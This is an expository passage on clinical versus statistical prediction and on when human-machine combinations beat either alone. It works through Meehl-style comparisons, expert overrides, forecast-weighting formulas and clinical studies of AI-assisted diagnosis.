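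Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the systematic reviews on reoffending and found that two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier and 89% had serious methodological weaknesses. Many used court or administrative decisions in place of experts' predictions. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies, covering 45,673 judgements, that directly compared the tools with unaided judgement. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, and this advantage remained after accounting for the studies' weaknesses.

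### A model that beats the judge it copies

A formula can judge better than an expert even when the people who built it had only that expert's judgements to work from. So although formulas can draw on far more recorded outcomes than any expert remembers, this can't fully explain why they do better.

Suppose a tutor reads six students' files and predicts their exam marks. A statistician takes only the school grades from the files and averages the tutor's predictions for each grade: 72 for an A, 62 for a B and 52 for a C. These averages form a model of the tutor.

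| Student | School grade | Tutor's prediction | Model of the tutor | Actual mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 78 | 72 | 70 |
| 2 | A | 66 | 72 | 66 |
| 3 | B | 58 | 62 | 65 |
| 4 | B | 66 | 62 | 59 |
| 5 | C | 58 | 52 | 56 |
| 6 | C | 46 | 52 | 56 |

The tutor misses by an average of 5.7 marks and the model by 3.7, although the statistician built the model without looking at the actual marks. The tutor was exactly right about student 2, where the model is six marks out, but over the whole group the tutor's departures from the usual prediction were unrelated to how well the students did. The model leaves out this noise but keeps the tutor's bias of giving too much weight to school grades. The statistician needs the actual marks to remove that bias. A line fitted to them predicts 68, 62 and 56, and misses these six students by an average of 1.7 marks, though it would probably do less well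 on new students.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether formulas that copy experts can judge better than the experts themselves. He used the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic using only their scores on a personality questionnaire. He compared these ratings with the patients' diagnoses of psychosis or neurosis. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses. A linear model of the psychologist, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results, reached 0.31. The models were more accurate than 26 of the 29 psychologists they copied. A simple formula derived from recorded diagnoses reached 0.44.

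Goldberg used an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome. Rₛ is how closely the judge's ratings follow a linear model of that judge, and G is how closely this model agrees with the best formula. The second part is whatever the judge sees that a linear formula misses, and C measures how well the judge's departures from the model match the formula's errors. The model itself is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is just G × Rₑ. It beats the judge when

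G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) > C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The left side is what the judge loses by being inconsistent, and the right side is what the judge gains from insights the model doesn't capture. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The loss comes to 0.072 and the gain to 0.046, so the model leads by about 0.03. The psychologists had some insight beyond the linear model, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy more than that insight raised it.

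Averaging several judges also removes noise. The average rating of all 29 psychologists reached 0.35, while a model of that average reached 0.33, because little noise remained and the model still left out the psychologists' insight. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalyses the same ratings and reports that models that account for how widely the scores in a profile vary match the psychologists' judgements better than linear models do, so the psychologists were apparently doing something more complicated than adding up scores.

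Models built to copy judges don't always beat them, and how well they do can depend on how the data are prepared. In a study of bankruptcy predictions, 43 loan officers classified 60 firms. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and the models built to copy them were right 72% of the time. When Goldberg rescaled some very skewed financial ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of the new models beat the officers they copied.

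### How little the weights matter

A formula's exact weights may matter less than applying them consistently. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes predicting the faculty's later ratings of 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon from an entrance exam, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college. A regression fitted to half the students and tested on the others reached a correlation of 0.38 with those ratings. Giving the three measures equal weight reached 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings reached only 0.19, but that figure is rough because Dawes could check them for just 23 students.

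Weighting cues equally is the tallying rule from Gigerenzer's competition, and its advantage again depends on a small sample, which Dawes puts at fewer than 15 or 20 cases for each cue. The measures must be on a common scale before they are added. Exam scores ran from 500 to 800 for serious applicants and grades from 3.0 to 4.0, so a sum of the raw numbers would depend almost entirely on the exam. This may help explain why Grove and Meehl found that simple sums of raw scores did worse than weighted formulas.

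Even poorly chosen weights lose surprisingly little. Take two cues on a common scale that have a correlation of ρ with each other. If one formula gives them weights a₁ and a₂ and another gives them b₁ and b₂, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions is

[a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ρ(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)] / √[(a₁² + a₂² + 2ρa₁a₂)(b₁² + b₂² + 2ρb₁b₂)]

Suppose the correlation ρ between the two cues is 0.5, and the best weights, 3 and 1, give the formula an accuracy of 0.50. Equal weights give predictions that correlate 0.96 with the best ones, so accuracy falls only to 0.48. Swapping the weights, so that the less important cue counts three times as much, lowers accuracy only to 0.42. A wrong sign does far more damage. If the weights are equal in size but the more important cue has the wrong sign, accuracy drops to −0.14, which is worse than guessing.

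Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, went further by choosing weights at random and fixing only their signs. *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, a chapter in a philosophy book on human judgement, reports that random weights matched the best-fitting ones and beat the experts in five data sets. The claim that they matched the best-fitting weights looks too strong. On Goldberg's patients, random weights reached about 0.30, slightly better than the typical psychologist but far below the 0.46 of the best weights.

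### What the expert supplies

Someone has to choose the cues for a formula and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes regards this as the real skill of experts, who are much better at choosing and describing information than at combining it. One of his examples is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Specialists examined the patients' biopsies, recorded the features they saw, and then rated each case's overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features recorded by the same doctors did predict survival.

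In another example, from 1941, a 30-item scale predicted which of five grades of recovery schizophrenia patients would reach after electroshock treatment. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, and some were as speculative as whether the patient had an "oral" or an "anal" character. By Grove and Meehl's figures for 343 patients, the scale was correct for 81% and the psychiatric staff for 45%, even though the staff's predictions may have influenced the later verdicts on who had recovered. Kuncel and colleagues conclude that experts should spend their time gathering information about candidates and use a formula to combine it.

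### Broken legs

An expert may also know something that the formula leaves out. Meehl imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a certain professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor recently broke a leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone would ignore the equation. Researchers now use the term "broken-leg case" whenever a person knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks. Each such fact may be rare, but there are so many kinds that together they could affect a good number of people.

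Meehl accepted all this but still doubted that experts should often depart from the formula, a step now called an override. When an expert and a formula give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, they are either both right or both wrong. So the expert can be more accurate than the formula only by being right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. Since experts were rarely more accurate in the studies, Grove and Meehl conclude that their departures from the formula were usually mistaken.

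An expert who corrects some of a formula's errors can lose the gain by overriding it too often. Suppose a formula answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 700 right. Ten of its 300 errors are broken-leg cases, where an unusual fact the formula leaves out makes its answer wrong, and the expert corrects all ten. The expert also overrides some other answers on hunches that carry no information. The formula would have been right on 70% of those, so 25 such overrides would lose ten right answers on average and cancel the gain.

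| Overrides on a hunch | Errors corrected | New errors made | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 710 |
| 20 | 16 | 14 | 702 |
| 30 | 19 | 21 | 698 |
| 90 | 37 | 63 | 674 |

With 25 hunches the expert would do no better than the formula alone, and with more would do worse, despite spotting every broken leg. Experts may not notice this, because they remember the errors they corrected more easily than the ones they introduced.

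The more certain a formula's prediction is, the stronger the evidence needed to override it. An 84% chance that the professor will go to the cinema is odds of 5.25 to 1. A new fact justifies betting against the trip only if it is more than 5.25 times as likely if the professor is staying at home as if the professor is going out. A hip cast easily passes that test, but a colleague's remark that the professor looked tired probably doesn't. Most of what a parole board notices about a prisoner is more like the remark, because the board can't be sure of the fact or of its effect on behaviour.

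Grove and Meehl admit a gap in their argument. Experts disagree with formulas either because they know something special about the case or because they weigh the ordinary facts inconsistently. Overrides based on special knowledge might improve predictions even though errors from inconsistent weighing are more common, and in that case telling experts never to override would make predictions worse. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two, though researchers have since examined real overrides in courts, hospitals and firms. Grove and Meehl advised allowing overrides but setting a high threshold for them.

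### When to trust an expert's intuition

Some experts do have excellent intuition. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who could sense that a building was about to collapse, while Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors in judgement. They worked together to find out why their views of experts differed so much, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The first is a regular environment, with stable signs of what will happen. The second is an adequate chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition can be trusted, since people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

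Chess satisfies both conditions, because a player sees the same kinds of position thousands of times and soon finds out whether a move was bad. Picking shares fails the first, because prices already reflect most of what an investor could notice. A psychotherapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark but may never learn how the patient is doing five years later, so their intuition can be good about the conversation but poor about the long-term outcome.

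The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked if it is missing or misleading. His best-known example of a wicked environment is that of an early twentieth-century physician famous for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The physician felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he gave patients the disease he had predicted, and every case seemed to confirm his skill.

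Wicked environments are usually less dramatic. An admissions committee sees how the students it accepted turn out but never learns how the rejected ones would have done, and a parole board has the same problem. This missing feedback may be why experience made so little difference in Grove's 136 studies. It is also a problem for a formula fitted to the committee's records, which contain no results for the rejected students. Formulas have a clearer advantage where the environment has regular but weak patterns. A sign that shifts a probability from 50% to 55% is very hard for a person to notice, but statistical analysis can detect it in a few thousand records.

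### Was the contest fair?

Some studies denied experts information they normally have, as experts often object. Goldberg's psychologists, for example, never met the patients. But in most of the 136 studies the experts had all the information that went into the formula and more, and the formula never had more than they did. In a study from 1943, college counsellors predicted first-year students' grades after reading test results and an eight-page personal record and then interviewing each student. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high-school record was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men, with a correlation of 0.45 against 0.35.

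Extra information can make predictions less accurate. *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules* cites several studies in which people who read a file and also held an unstructured interview made worse predictions than the file alone would have supported. Interviews provide many vivid details, but few have much to do with later performance.

Recht raises a deeper objection, which is that the rules of the contest favour formulas almost by definition. Suppose that a proportion q of the people with identical records will reoffend, and that a forecaster gives each of them the same probability p. If the penalty for each forecast is the squared distance from what happens (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), the average penalty is

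q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The average penalty is smallest when p equals q. If 30 of 100 such people reoffend, the best possible forecast is 30% for everyone, with an average penalty of 0.21. A judge who gives half of them 10% and the other half 50%, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, has an average penalty of 0.25. The formula's forecast is the past rate, so if the future resembles the past, an expert with the same data has almost no room to do better.

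The experiments were still worth running, because Recht's mathematical argument did not guarantee their results. Nobody knows q in advance, and a formula fitted to a small or outdated sample can misestimate it. Most of the experts also had facts that the formula lacked. They could have beaten it by using those facts to tell apart people whose recorded data were identical, but they mostly failed to do so.

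His point about scope is stronger. The comparison covers only questions with a short list of possible answers, machine-readable data, and success measured on average. Meehl set these limits himself and thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what might explain a strange set of symptoms. The choice of outcome matters too. Dawes would have liked to predict how fulfilling the Oregon students' careers would be, but finding out would have taken at least 20 years, so he used the faculty's ratings. If a committee was choosing for the long term, its judgement might be better than a score of 0.19 suggests, though nobody has shown that it is.

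Some critics go further and say that averages are irrelevant to a unique person. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette and can choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and one with five bullets. The prisoner will pull the trigger only once, but the odds still matter. This answers the objection to statistical prediction, but not Recht's concern that a doctor or a trial judge may properly care about benefits that the score leaves out.

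Formulas also go out of date. Recht argues that they quickly lose accuracy as populations change, and that some medical risk scores still stay in use for decades. Kuncel and colleagues reply that jobs change slowly and that weighted sums still work when the weights are somewhat wrong. Both can be right, because a correlation measures only how closely predictions and results rise and fall together. If everyone's risk of reoffending doubled, a parole formula could still rank people correctly by risk while giving each of them about half the correct probability. The remedy is to keep a count of how predictions compare with results, which Grove and Meehl thought a supervised clerk could do, and to refit the formula when the two diverge.

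## Under what conditions can a person and a machine together beat both alone?

An expert who is less accurate than a formula can still improve its predictions by being right about some of the cases it gets wrong. Meehl's comparisons could not test this, because they measured only which side was right more often. Whether a hybrid outperforms both the person and the machine also depends on error correlation, the degree to which the two err on the same cases in the same direction. A correlation of 1 means their errors rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means the errors are unrelated. A negative value means that when one guesses too high, the other tends to guess too low.

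### Averaging two estimates

Suppose an estate agent and a computer model value the same houses. Neither is biased, but the model's errors have a standard deviation of £10,000 and the agent's £15,000. In units of £10,000, that makes σ_M = 1 for the model and σ_H = 1.5 for the agent. If the agency averages the two valuations, giving the agent a weight of w and the model 1 − w, the variance of the error is

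V(w) = (1 − w)²σ_M² + w²σ_H² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Mσ_H

where ρ is the error correlation. At w = 0 the agency is using the model alone. Whether a little of the agent's opinion would help depends on the slope of V at that point, which is

V′(0) = 2σ_M(ρσ_H − σ_M)

The error shrinks as the agent gains weight only if this slope is negative, which requires

ρ < σ_M / σ_H

So the worse estimate deserves a positive weight only if the error correlation is smaller than the better one's standard deviation divided by the worse one's. Here the cut-off is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Below it, the best weight for the agent is

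w = (σ_M² − ρσ_Mσ_H) / (σ_M² + σ_H² − 2ρσ_Mσ_H)

| Error correlation | Best weight for the agent | Variance of the best mix | Variance of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.31 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the best mix barely improves on the model alone, which has a variance of 1. The standard deviation falls from £10,000 to about £9,800, a reduction that may not be worth the agent's fee. A plain average of the two valuations does worse than the model alone once the correlation exceeds 0.25. Equal shares worked well for investors partly because no asset was clearly better than the others, but here the model is clearly better than the agent.

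The cut-off makes sense if you think of each valuation as an average of equally reliable clues. Suppose the model uses nine clues and the agent uses four of the same nine. The agent's errors are then 1.5 times as large as the model's, and the error correlation is 0.67, which is the cut-off. The agent's valuation gets no weight because the model has already used everything the agent knows. If one of the agent's four clues is something the model lacks, such as a smell of damp, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the agent's valuation gets a small weight. Above the cut-off, the formula gives the agent a negative weight, moving the combined valuation away from the agent's. That can work in theory, but it requires a very precise estimate of the correlation.

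*Forecast combinations* (2022), a research review, traces this method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, who weighted two forecasts to minimise the variance of the combined error. The best mix can never be worse than the better forecast, because the other can have a weight of zero. But this guarantee assumes that both forecasts are unbiased, that the sizes of their errors stay stable and that someone knows the right weights.

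A similar condition applies to forecasts stated as probabilities. Suppose a person gave 80% to what happened on Monday and 40% to what happened on Tuesday, while a machine gave 40% and then 80%. One common way to score forecasters is to multiply the probabilities they gave to what happened. The person and the machine both score 0.32, while their average, 60% on both days, scores 0.36. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves when mixing a forecast with the historical record helps in this way. The proof uses the ratio of the forecast's probability for each outcome to the record's. Some mixture beats both sources if the average of these ratios and the average of their inverses are both above 1, which requires each source to do better than the other on some occasions. In the example, the ratios of the person's probabilities to the machine's are 2 and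 0.5, so both averages are 1.25.

An average can also be closer to the truth than either estimate on a single house, as when the agent says £300,000, the model says £340,000 and the house sells for £320,000. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a stricter standard of synergy based on this, in which the hybrid must beat the better of the two on each case. A procedure that picks either the person's answer or the machine's can never meet this standard, since at best it ties. Ferrario suggests that the stricter standard may suit high-stakes decisions. The usual standard seems more useful for a clinic choosing how to work, because no clinic can always pick the answer that will turn out to be better.

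### Yes-or-no decisions

If a radiologist says "cancer" and the software says "no cancer", there is nothing in between to choose, and one of them is right. The hybrid can gain only by siding with the right one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses the term "opportunity" for the cases that the machine gets wrong and the person gets right. If e_M and e_H are the two error rates, the opportunity is

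e_M − (e_M × e_H + c)

where c is the covariance of their errors, or how much more often both are wrong than chance would produce.

Suppose a radiologist misreads 20 scans in 100 and software misreads 12. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on an average of 2.4 scans in 100, so the radiologist could correct the software's other 9.6 errors. If the radiologist misreads every scan the software misreads, the radiologist can't correct any of the software's errors, even though both are as accurate as before.

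Someone still has to take the opportunity. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse studies in which a clinician gives a first answer, sees the machine's answer and then gives a final one. Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Here they are with the counts from two of the studies, using 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

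| Pattern | Clinician's first answer | Machine's answer | Final answer | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
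| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |

Campagner and colleagues define two conditions. Human Correction means that when the final answer sides with the person against the machine, the machine is wrong more often than right. Algorithmic Correction means that when the final answer sides with the machine against the person, the person is wrong more often than right. If n stands for the number of cases with a given pattern, the conditions are

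Human Correction: n(101) > n(010)

Algorithmic Correction: n(011) > n(100)

Their Theorem 1 applies when clinicians never abandon an answer that the machine shares. Synergy then occurs if and only if both conditions hold. The proof is by subtraction. The hybrid and the machine differ only on patterns 101, where the hybrid gains a right answer, and 010, where it loses one. The hybrid and the person differ only on 011 and 100.

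Real clinicians do sometimes abandon an answer that the machine shares, and Theorem 4 allows for this. There is synergy exactly when

n(101) − n(010) > n(110) − n(001)

n(011) − n(100) > n(110) − n(001)

The first line is the condition for the hybrid to beat the machine, and the second is the condition for it to beat the person. The right-hand side is the net loss from changing answers on which the person and the machine agreed. If those changes do more good than harm, this loss is negative and both conditions are easier to meet.

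These theorems hold for any set of yes-or-no cases, but they only restate what synergy is and can't predict whether a new clinic will achieve it. They are useful for finding where a hybrid loses its advantage.

### Seven clinical studies

In the knee study, 12 radiologists gave 1,548 answers with the help of a simulated machine. They were right 76% of the time before seeing the machine's answers and 77% after, but the machine alone was right 80% of the time. The Algorithmic Correction condition held, by 46 cases to 21. The Human Correction condition failed because the radiologists kept a wrong answer when the machine was right in 238 cases, and kept a right answer when the machine was wrong in only 202.

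In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists used a real AI tool to diagnose lesions on video clips. Their accuracy rose from 77% without the tool to 80% with it. The tool alone was 73% accurate, so the combination achieved synergy. Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction both held, by 954 to 251 and 827 to 540 respectively. The endoscopists also changed 418 answers that matched the tool's, and 245 of those changes were from wrong to right.

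Three of the seven studies showed synergy:

| Study | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Together | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | yes |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | yes |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | yes |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | no |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | no |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | no |
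| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | no |

All seven showed augmentation, meaning the clinicians did better with the machine than without it. Synergy appeared only where the clinicians started out at least slightly more accurate than the machine. Campagner and colleagues call augmentation without synergy a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it.

The counts don't support that explanation well. In the four studies without synergy, clinicians rarely gave up a correct diagnosis because of the machine. Those who were right when the machine was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time. The bigger problem was that clinicians who were wrong when the machine was right also kept their answer 59% to 84% of the time. The knee radiologists were the extreme case. When the machine's answer differed from theirs, they kept 91% of their right answers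 and 84% of their wrong ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. By contrast, the endoscopists in the colorectal study kept 64% of their right answers and only 23% of their wrong ones.

A person can accept most of a machine's good advice, reject most of its bad advice, and still do worse than the machine alone. Suppose that a machine is right in 90 of its disagreements with a doctor and wrong in 14. If the doctor accepts 60 of the 90 good answers and rejects 10 of the 14 bad ones, this adds 30 errors to the machine's total and removes 10, leaving 20 more than the machine would have made alone. Synergy is also possible when the person rejects most of the good advice. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians kept two-thirds of their wrong answers when the machine was right, but still beat it because they had been right in more of the disagreements to start with.

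Seven studies are too few to establish a pattern, and Campagner and colleagues offer them as illustrations of the theory. The largest gain came from a study with only 12 X-ray images, and five of the seven used a simulated machine. The clinicians also got a second look at each case, which may have helped on its own. In the X-ray study, the clinicians corrected 10 of the 14 answers that both they and the machine had got wrong, and those corrections can't have come from the machine's answers.

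### Why no simple rule is safe

If people are bad at deciding when to trust the machine, an organisation might use a fixed rule instead, such as averaging the two probabilities or following whichever side is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that such rules can make things worse, even when both sides are calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if 80% of the events they rate at 80% happen, and likewise for every other probability.

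An invented example shows how a rule can fail. A loan officer and a program each estimate the probability that 100 applicants will repay:

| Officer's estimate | Program's estimate | Applicants | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 60 | all repay |
| 80% | 40% | 15 | all default |
| 40% | 80% | 15 | all default |
| 40% | 40% | 10 | all repay |

The officer and the program are both calibrated. Each gives 75 applicants an 80% chance of repaying, and 60 of them repay. Each gives the other 25 a 40% chance, and 10 of them repay. If the bank followed either one alone and lent to everyone rated above 50%, it would be right about 75 applicants. But if it averages the two estimates, the 30 applicants on whom they disagree come out at 60%. The bank lends to them and all 30 default. It also refuses the 10 good applicants whom both rated at 40%, so it is right about only 60 people. Following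 the more confident side gives the same result, because 80% is further from 50% than 40% is.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. Any such rule that never does worse than the *less* accurate of the two must always follow the same one, except when the other is completely certain and therefore, being calibrated, always right. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the 5% of errors might be concentrated in the cases where the two disagree. Peng and colleagues suggest that one side could decide by default while the other overrides only obvious mistakes, which is close to Meehl's advice about broken legs.

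The theorem covers rules that use a calibrated probability for every case, though Campagner and colleagues describe it as covering rules that use only each side's overall accuracy. Calibrated probabilities provide much more information than overall accuracy. If even they can't guarantee synergy, neither can knowing that the officer and the program are each right 75% of the time.

The theorem implies that nobody can rule out a simple rule failing without knowing more about how the person's and the machine's errors are related. It doesn't imply that simple rules usually fail. It would help to know, for example, that the errors are independent. If three jurors are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 65% of the time. But a person and a machine may not err independently, especially if the machine learned from people's decisions.

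The other kind is a record of how cases turned out for each combination of answers. With the table above, the bank would lend when the two estimates agree, refuse when they differ, and be right about all 100 applicants. The record can also show which kinds of case each side handles better. Suppose that software misreads 5% of ordinary scans and 30% of scans with implants, while a radiologist misreads 10% of both. If one scan in five shows an implant, each misreads 10% overall, but sending the implant scans to the radiologist and the rest to the software cuts the error rate to 6%. Ferrario summarises a related result by Kate Donahue and two colleagues. If the hybrid's error rate on each kind of case lies between those of its two members, synergy is impossible when one member is at least as good as the other on every kind.

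Several researchers have built models that learn from such records. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) combines people's and machines' classifications of images, taking account of how each expresses confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts this method to language models and uses past answers to estimate the correlation between human and machine judgements. Both methods need enough cases with known answers.

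### When the user doesn't know how good the machine is

Someone using a new machine, or an old machine for a new task, has no such record. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study what a careful user can do in that situation. Their example is a scientist who wants to predict the results of experiments. The scientist can easily get a hundred predictions from a language model and see how closely they resemble their own, but would have to run the experiments to find out how accurate the model's predictions are.

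If the scientist knew how good the model was, they could give it the right weight, and almost any model would help as long as it contained some information they lacked. Without that knowledge, they need a weight that improves the forecast across the whole range of model quality they consider possible.

Let θ be the true result, h the scientist's forecast and a the model's. The model helps if its forecast tends to be high when the truth is higher than the scientist thinks. Byun and Wilder show that

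Cov(θ − h, a) = s × Cov(θ, a) − Cov(errors)

where s is the share of the variation in the scientist's forecasts that is due to error. Suppose that the model's forecast comes out surprisingly high. The truth may be higher than the scientist thought, in which case the scientist should revise upwards. That is the first term. But the model may be making the same mistake as the scientist, in which case the truth is lower than both forecasts and the scientist should revise downwards. That is the second term when the errors are positively correlated. A scientist who doesn't know how good the model is can't tell which is more likely. If the errors are negatively correlated, both terms point upwards and the scientist can safely revise in that direction, provided the model has at least some known minimum association with the truth.

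Positively correlated errors leave less room. A guaranteed gain then requires

largest possible Cov(errors) < s × smallest possible Cov(θ, a)

For example, suppose the truth and the model's forecast each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is at least 0.4. If a quarter of the variation in the scientist's forecasts is error, the model is safe to use only if the error covariance is below 0.1. At an error covariance of 0.05, the guaranteed improvement is 1% of the scientist's squared error. If 60% of the variation is error, the limit rises to 0.24, and the guaranteed improvement at 0.05 is about 6%. So when errors are shared, people whose own forecasts are poor can most safely rely on an unfamiliar machine.

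Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between people's errors and those of two OpenAI language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.216 on the results of 43 social science experiments. The ForecastBench figure is doubtful. The average squared error there was 0.51 for people and 0.45 for the model, while answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25. Something unusual in the questions or the scoring may have pushed both sets of errors in the same direction.

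The researchers also tried to make the models' errors more useful by changing the instructions, for example by asking for a different line of reasoning. Only one of 12 attempts turned a positive correlation negative, and in that one they told the model to give a deliberately unreasonable forecast, in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. On the social science experiments, this raised the model's error from 0.029 to 0.035 but changed the correlation to −0.34. The combined forecast became slightly better, which shows that a less accurate model can be more useful in combination with people.

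The gains from adding the model's forecasts were small, though. Rescaling people's forecasts to fit the results of the experiments cut their squared error from 0.0104 to 0.0052 without any forecast from a language model. Adding the model's ordinary forecasts reduced it to 0.0051, and adding the contrarian ones reduced it to 0.0049. Byun and Wilder also compare the combination only with the person alone, so their conditions concern augmentation rather than synergy.

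Weights learned from past cases can be relied on only for cases that resemble them, because weights that suit one subject may not suit another. Byun and Wilder fitted weights on other topics and used them for experiments on attitudes to immigration. The squared error was about six times as large as with weights fitted to immigration itself. On several other topics, using weights fitted elsewhere made almost no difference.

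### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also lose the benefit of a good machine by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose software reads the image of the woman whose positive mammogram meant a 9% chance of cancer, or odds of 10 to 99, and it also reports a positive result. A positive result is ten times as likely with cancer as without it, so a doctor who treats the software's reading as a second, independent test will multiply the odds by ten and get 100 to 99, or about 50%. If the software only repeated what the first reading found, the chance of cancer is still 9%.

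This mistake is called correlation neglect. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, warns that a radiologist may take the machine's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. When the sources really are independent, it is correct to treat them that way, and the gain can be large. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. One positive result raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent positive results raise it to 83%.

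Amin and colleagues model what happens between these extremes. Person and machine each average a number of clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate's error, so more clues mean higher precision. If the precisions are τ₀ for what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's clues and τ_A for the machine's, the expected squared errors are

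person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

machine alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

person with machine: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The last line describes a person who knows how precise each source is but treats them as independent. Its second term is the penalty for overlap. Here are the results when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the person already has 60% of the machine's clues, with a column for an ideal user who allows for the overlap:

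| Machine's precision | Person alone | Machine alone | Person who double-counts | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

The weak machine makes the person slightly worse, because it adds little new information and the person counts what they already knew twice. With the machine that is as good as the person, the pair does better than either alone. The strongest machine still helps the person, but it does better alone than the pair does.

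Synergy therefore exists only between two thresholds of machine ability. The machine must be good enough to make up for the double-counting, which requires

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

and not so good that the person's misuse of it outweighs what the person adds. In this example, the thresholds are 0.4 and about 1.2 times the person's own precision. The pattern depends on the overlap. When less than half of the machine's clues are old news to the person, even a weak machine helps, and only the upper threshold remains. At an overlap of 25%, for instance, synergy lasts until the machine is about 2.6 times as precise as the person. When the overlap is very high, the two thresholds cross and synergy is impossible. With these numbers that happens above 75%.

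Double-counting doesn't explain every case of people misusing a machine. A person who double-counts takes the machine's answer fully into account, but the knee radiologists mostly ignored it when it disagreed with them. The double-counting model also assumes that people know exactly how precise they and the machine are, which Byun and Wilder's scientist doesn't know.

Amin and colleagues suggest training machines to predict what people miss, and designing displays that separate new evidence from what the user already has. The second remedy would move a person towards the ideal user in the table. With a machine as precise as the person, the error would fall from 0.467 to 0.444. With the strongest machine, the person would go from doing worse than the machine alone to doing slightly better, with an error of 0.397 compared with the machine's 0.400.

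## What happens in experiments when people decide with machine advice?

When people see a machine's advice before deciding, on average they do better than they would alone, but not as well as the person or the machine, whichever does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reached this conclusion in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured people alone, a machine alone and the two together, on tasks that ranged from classifying images to writing code.

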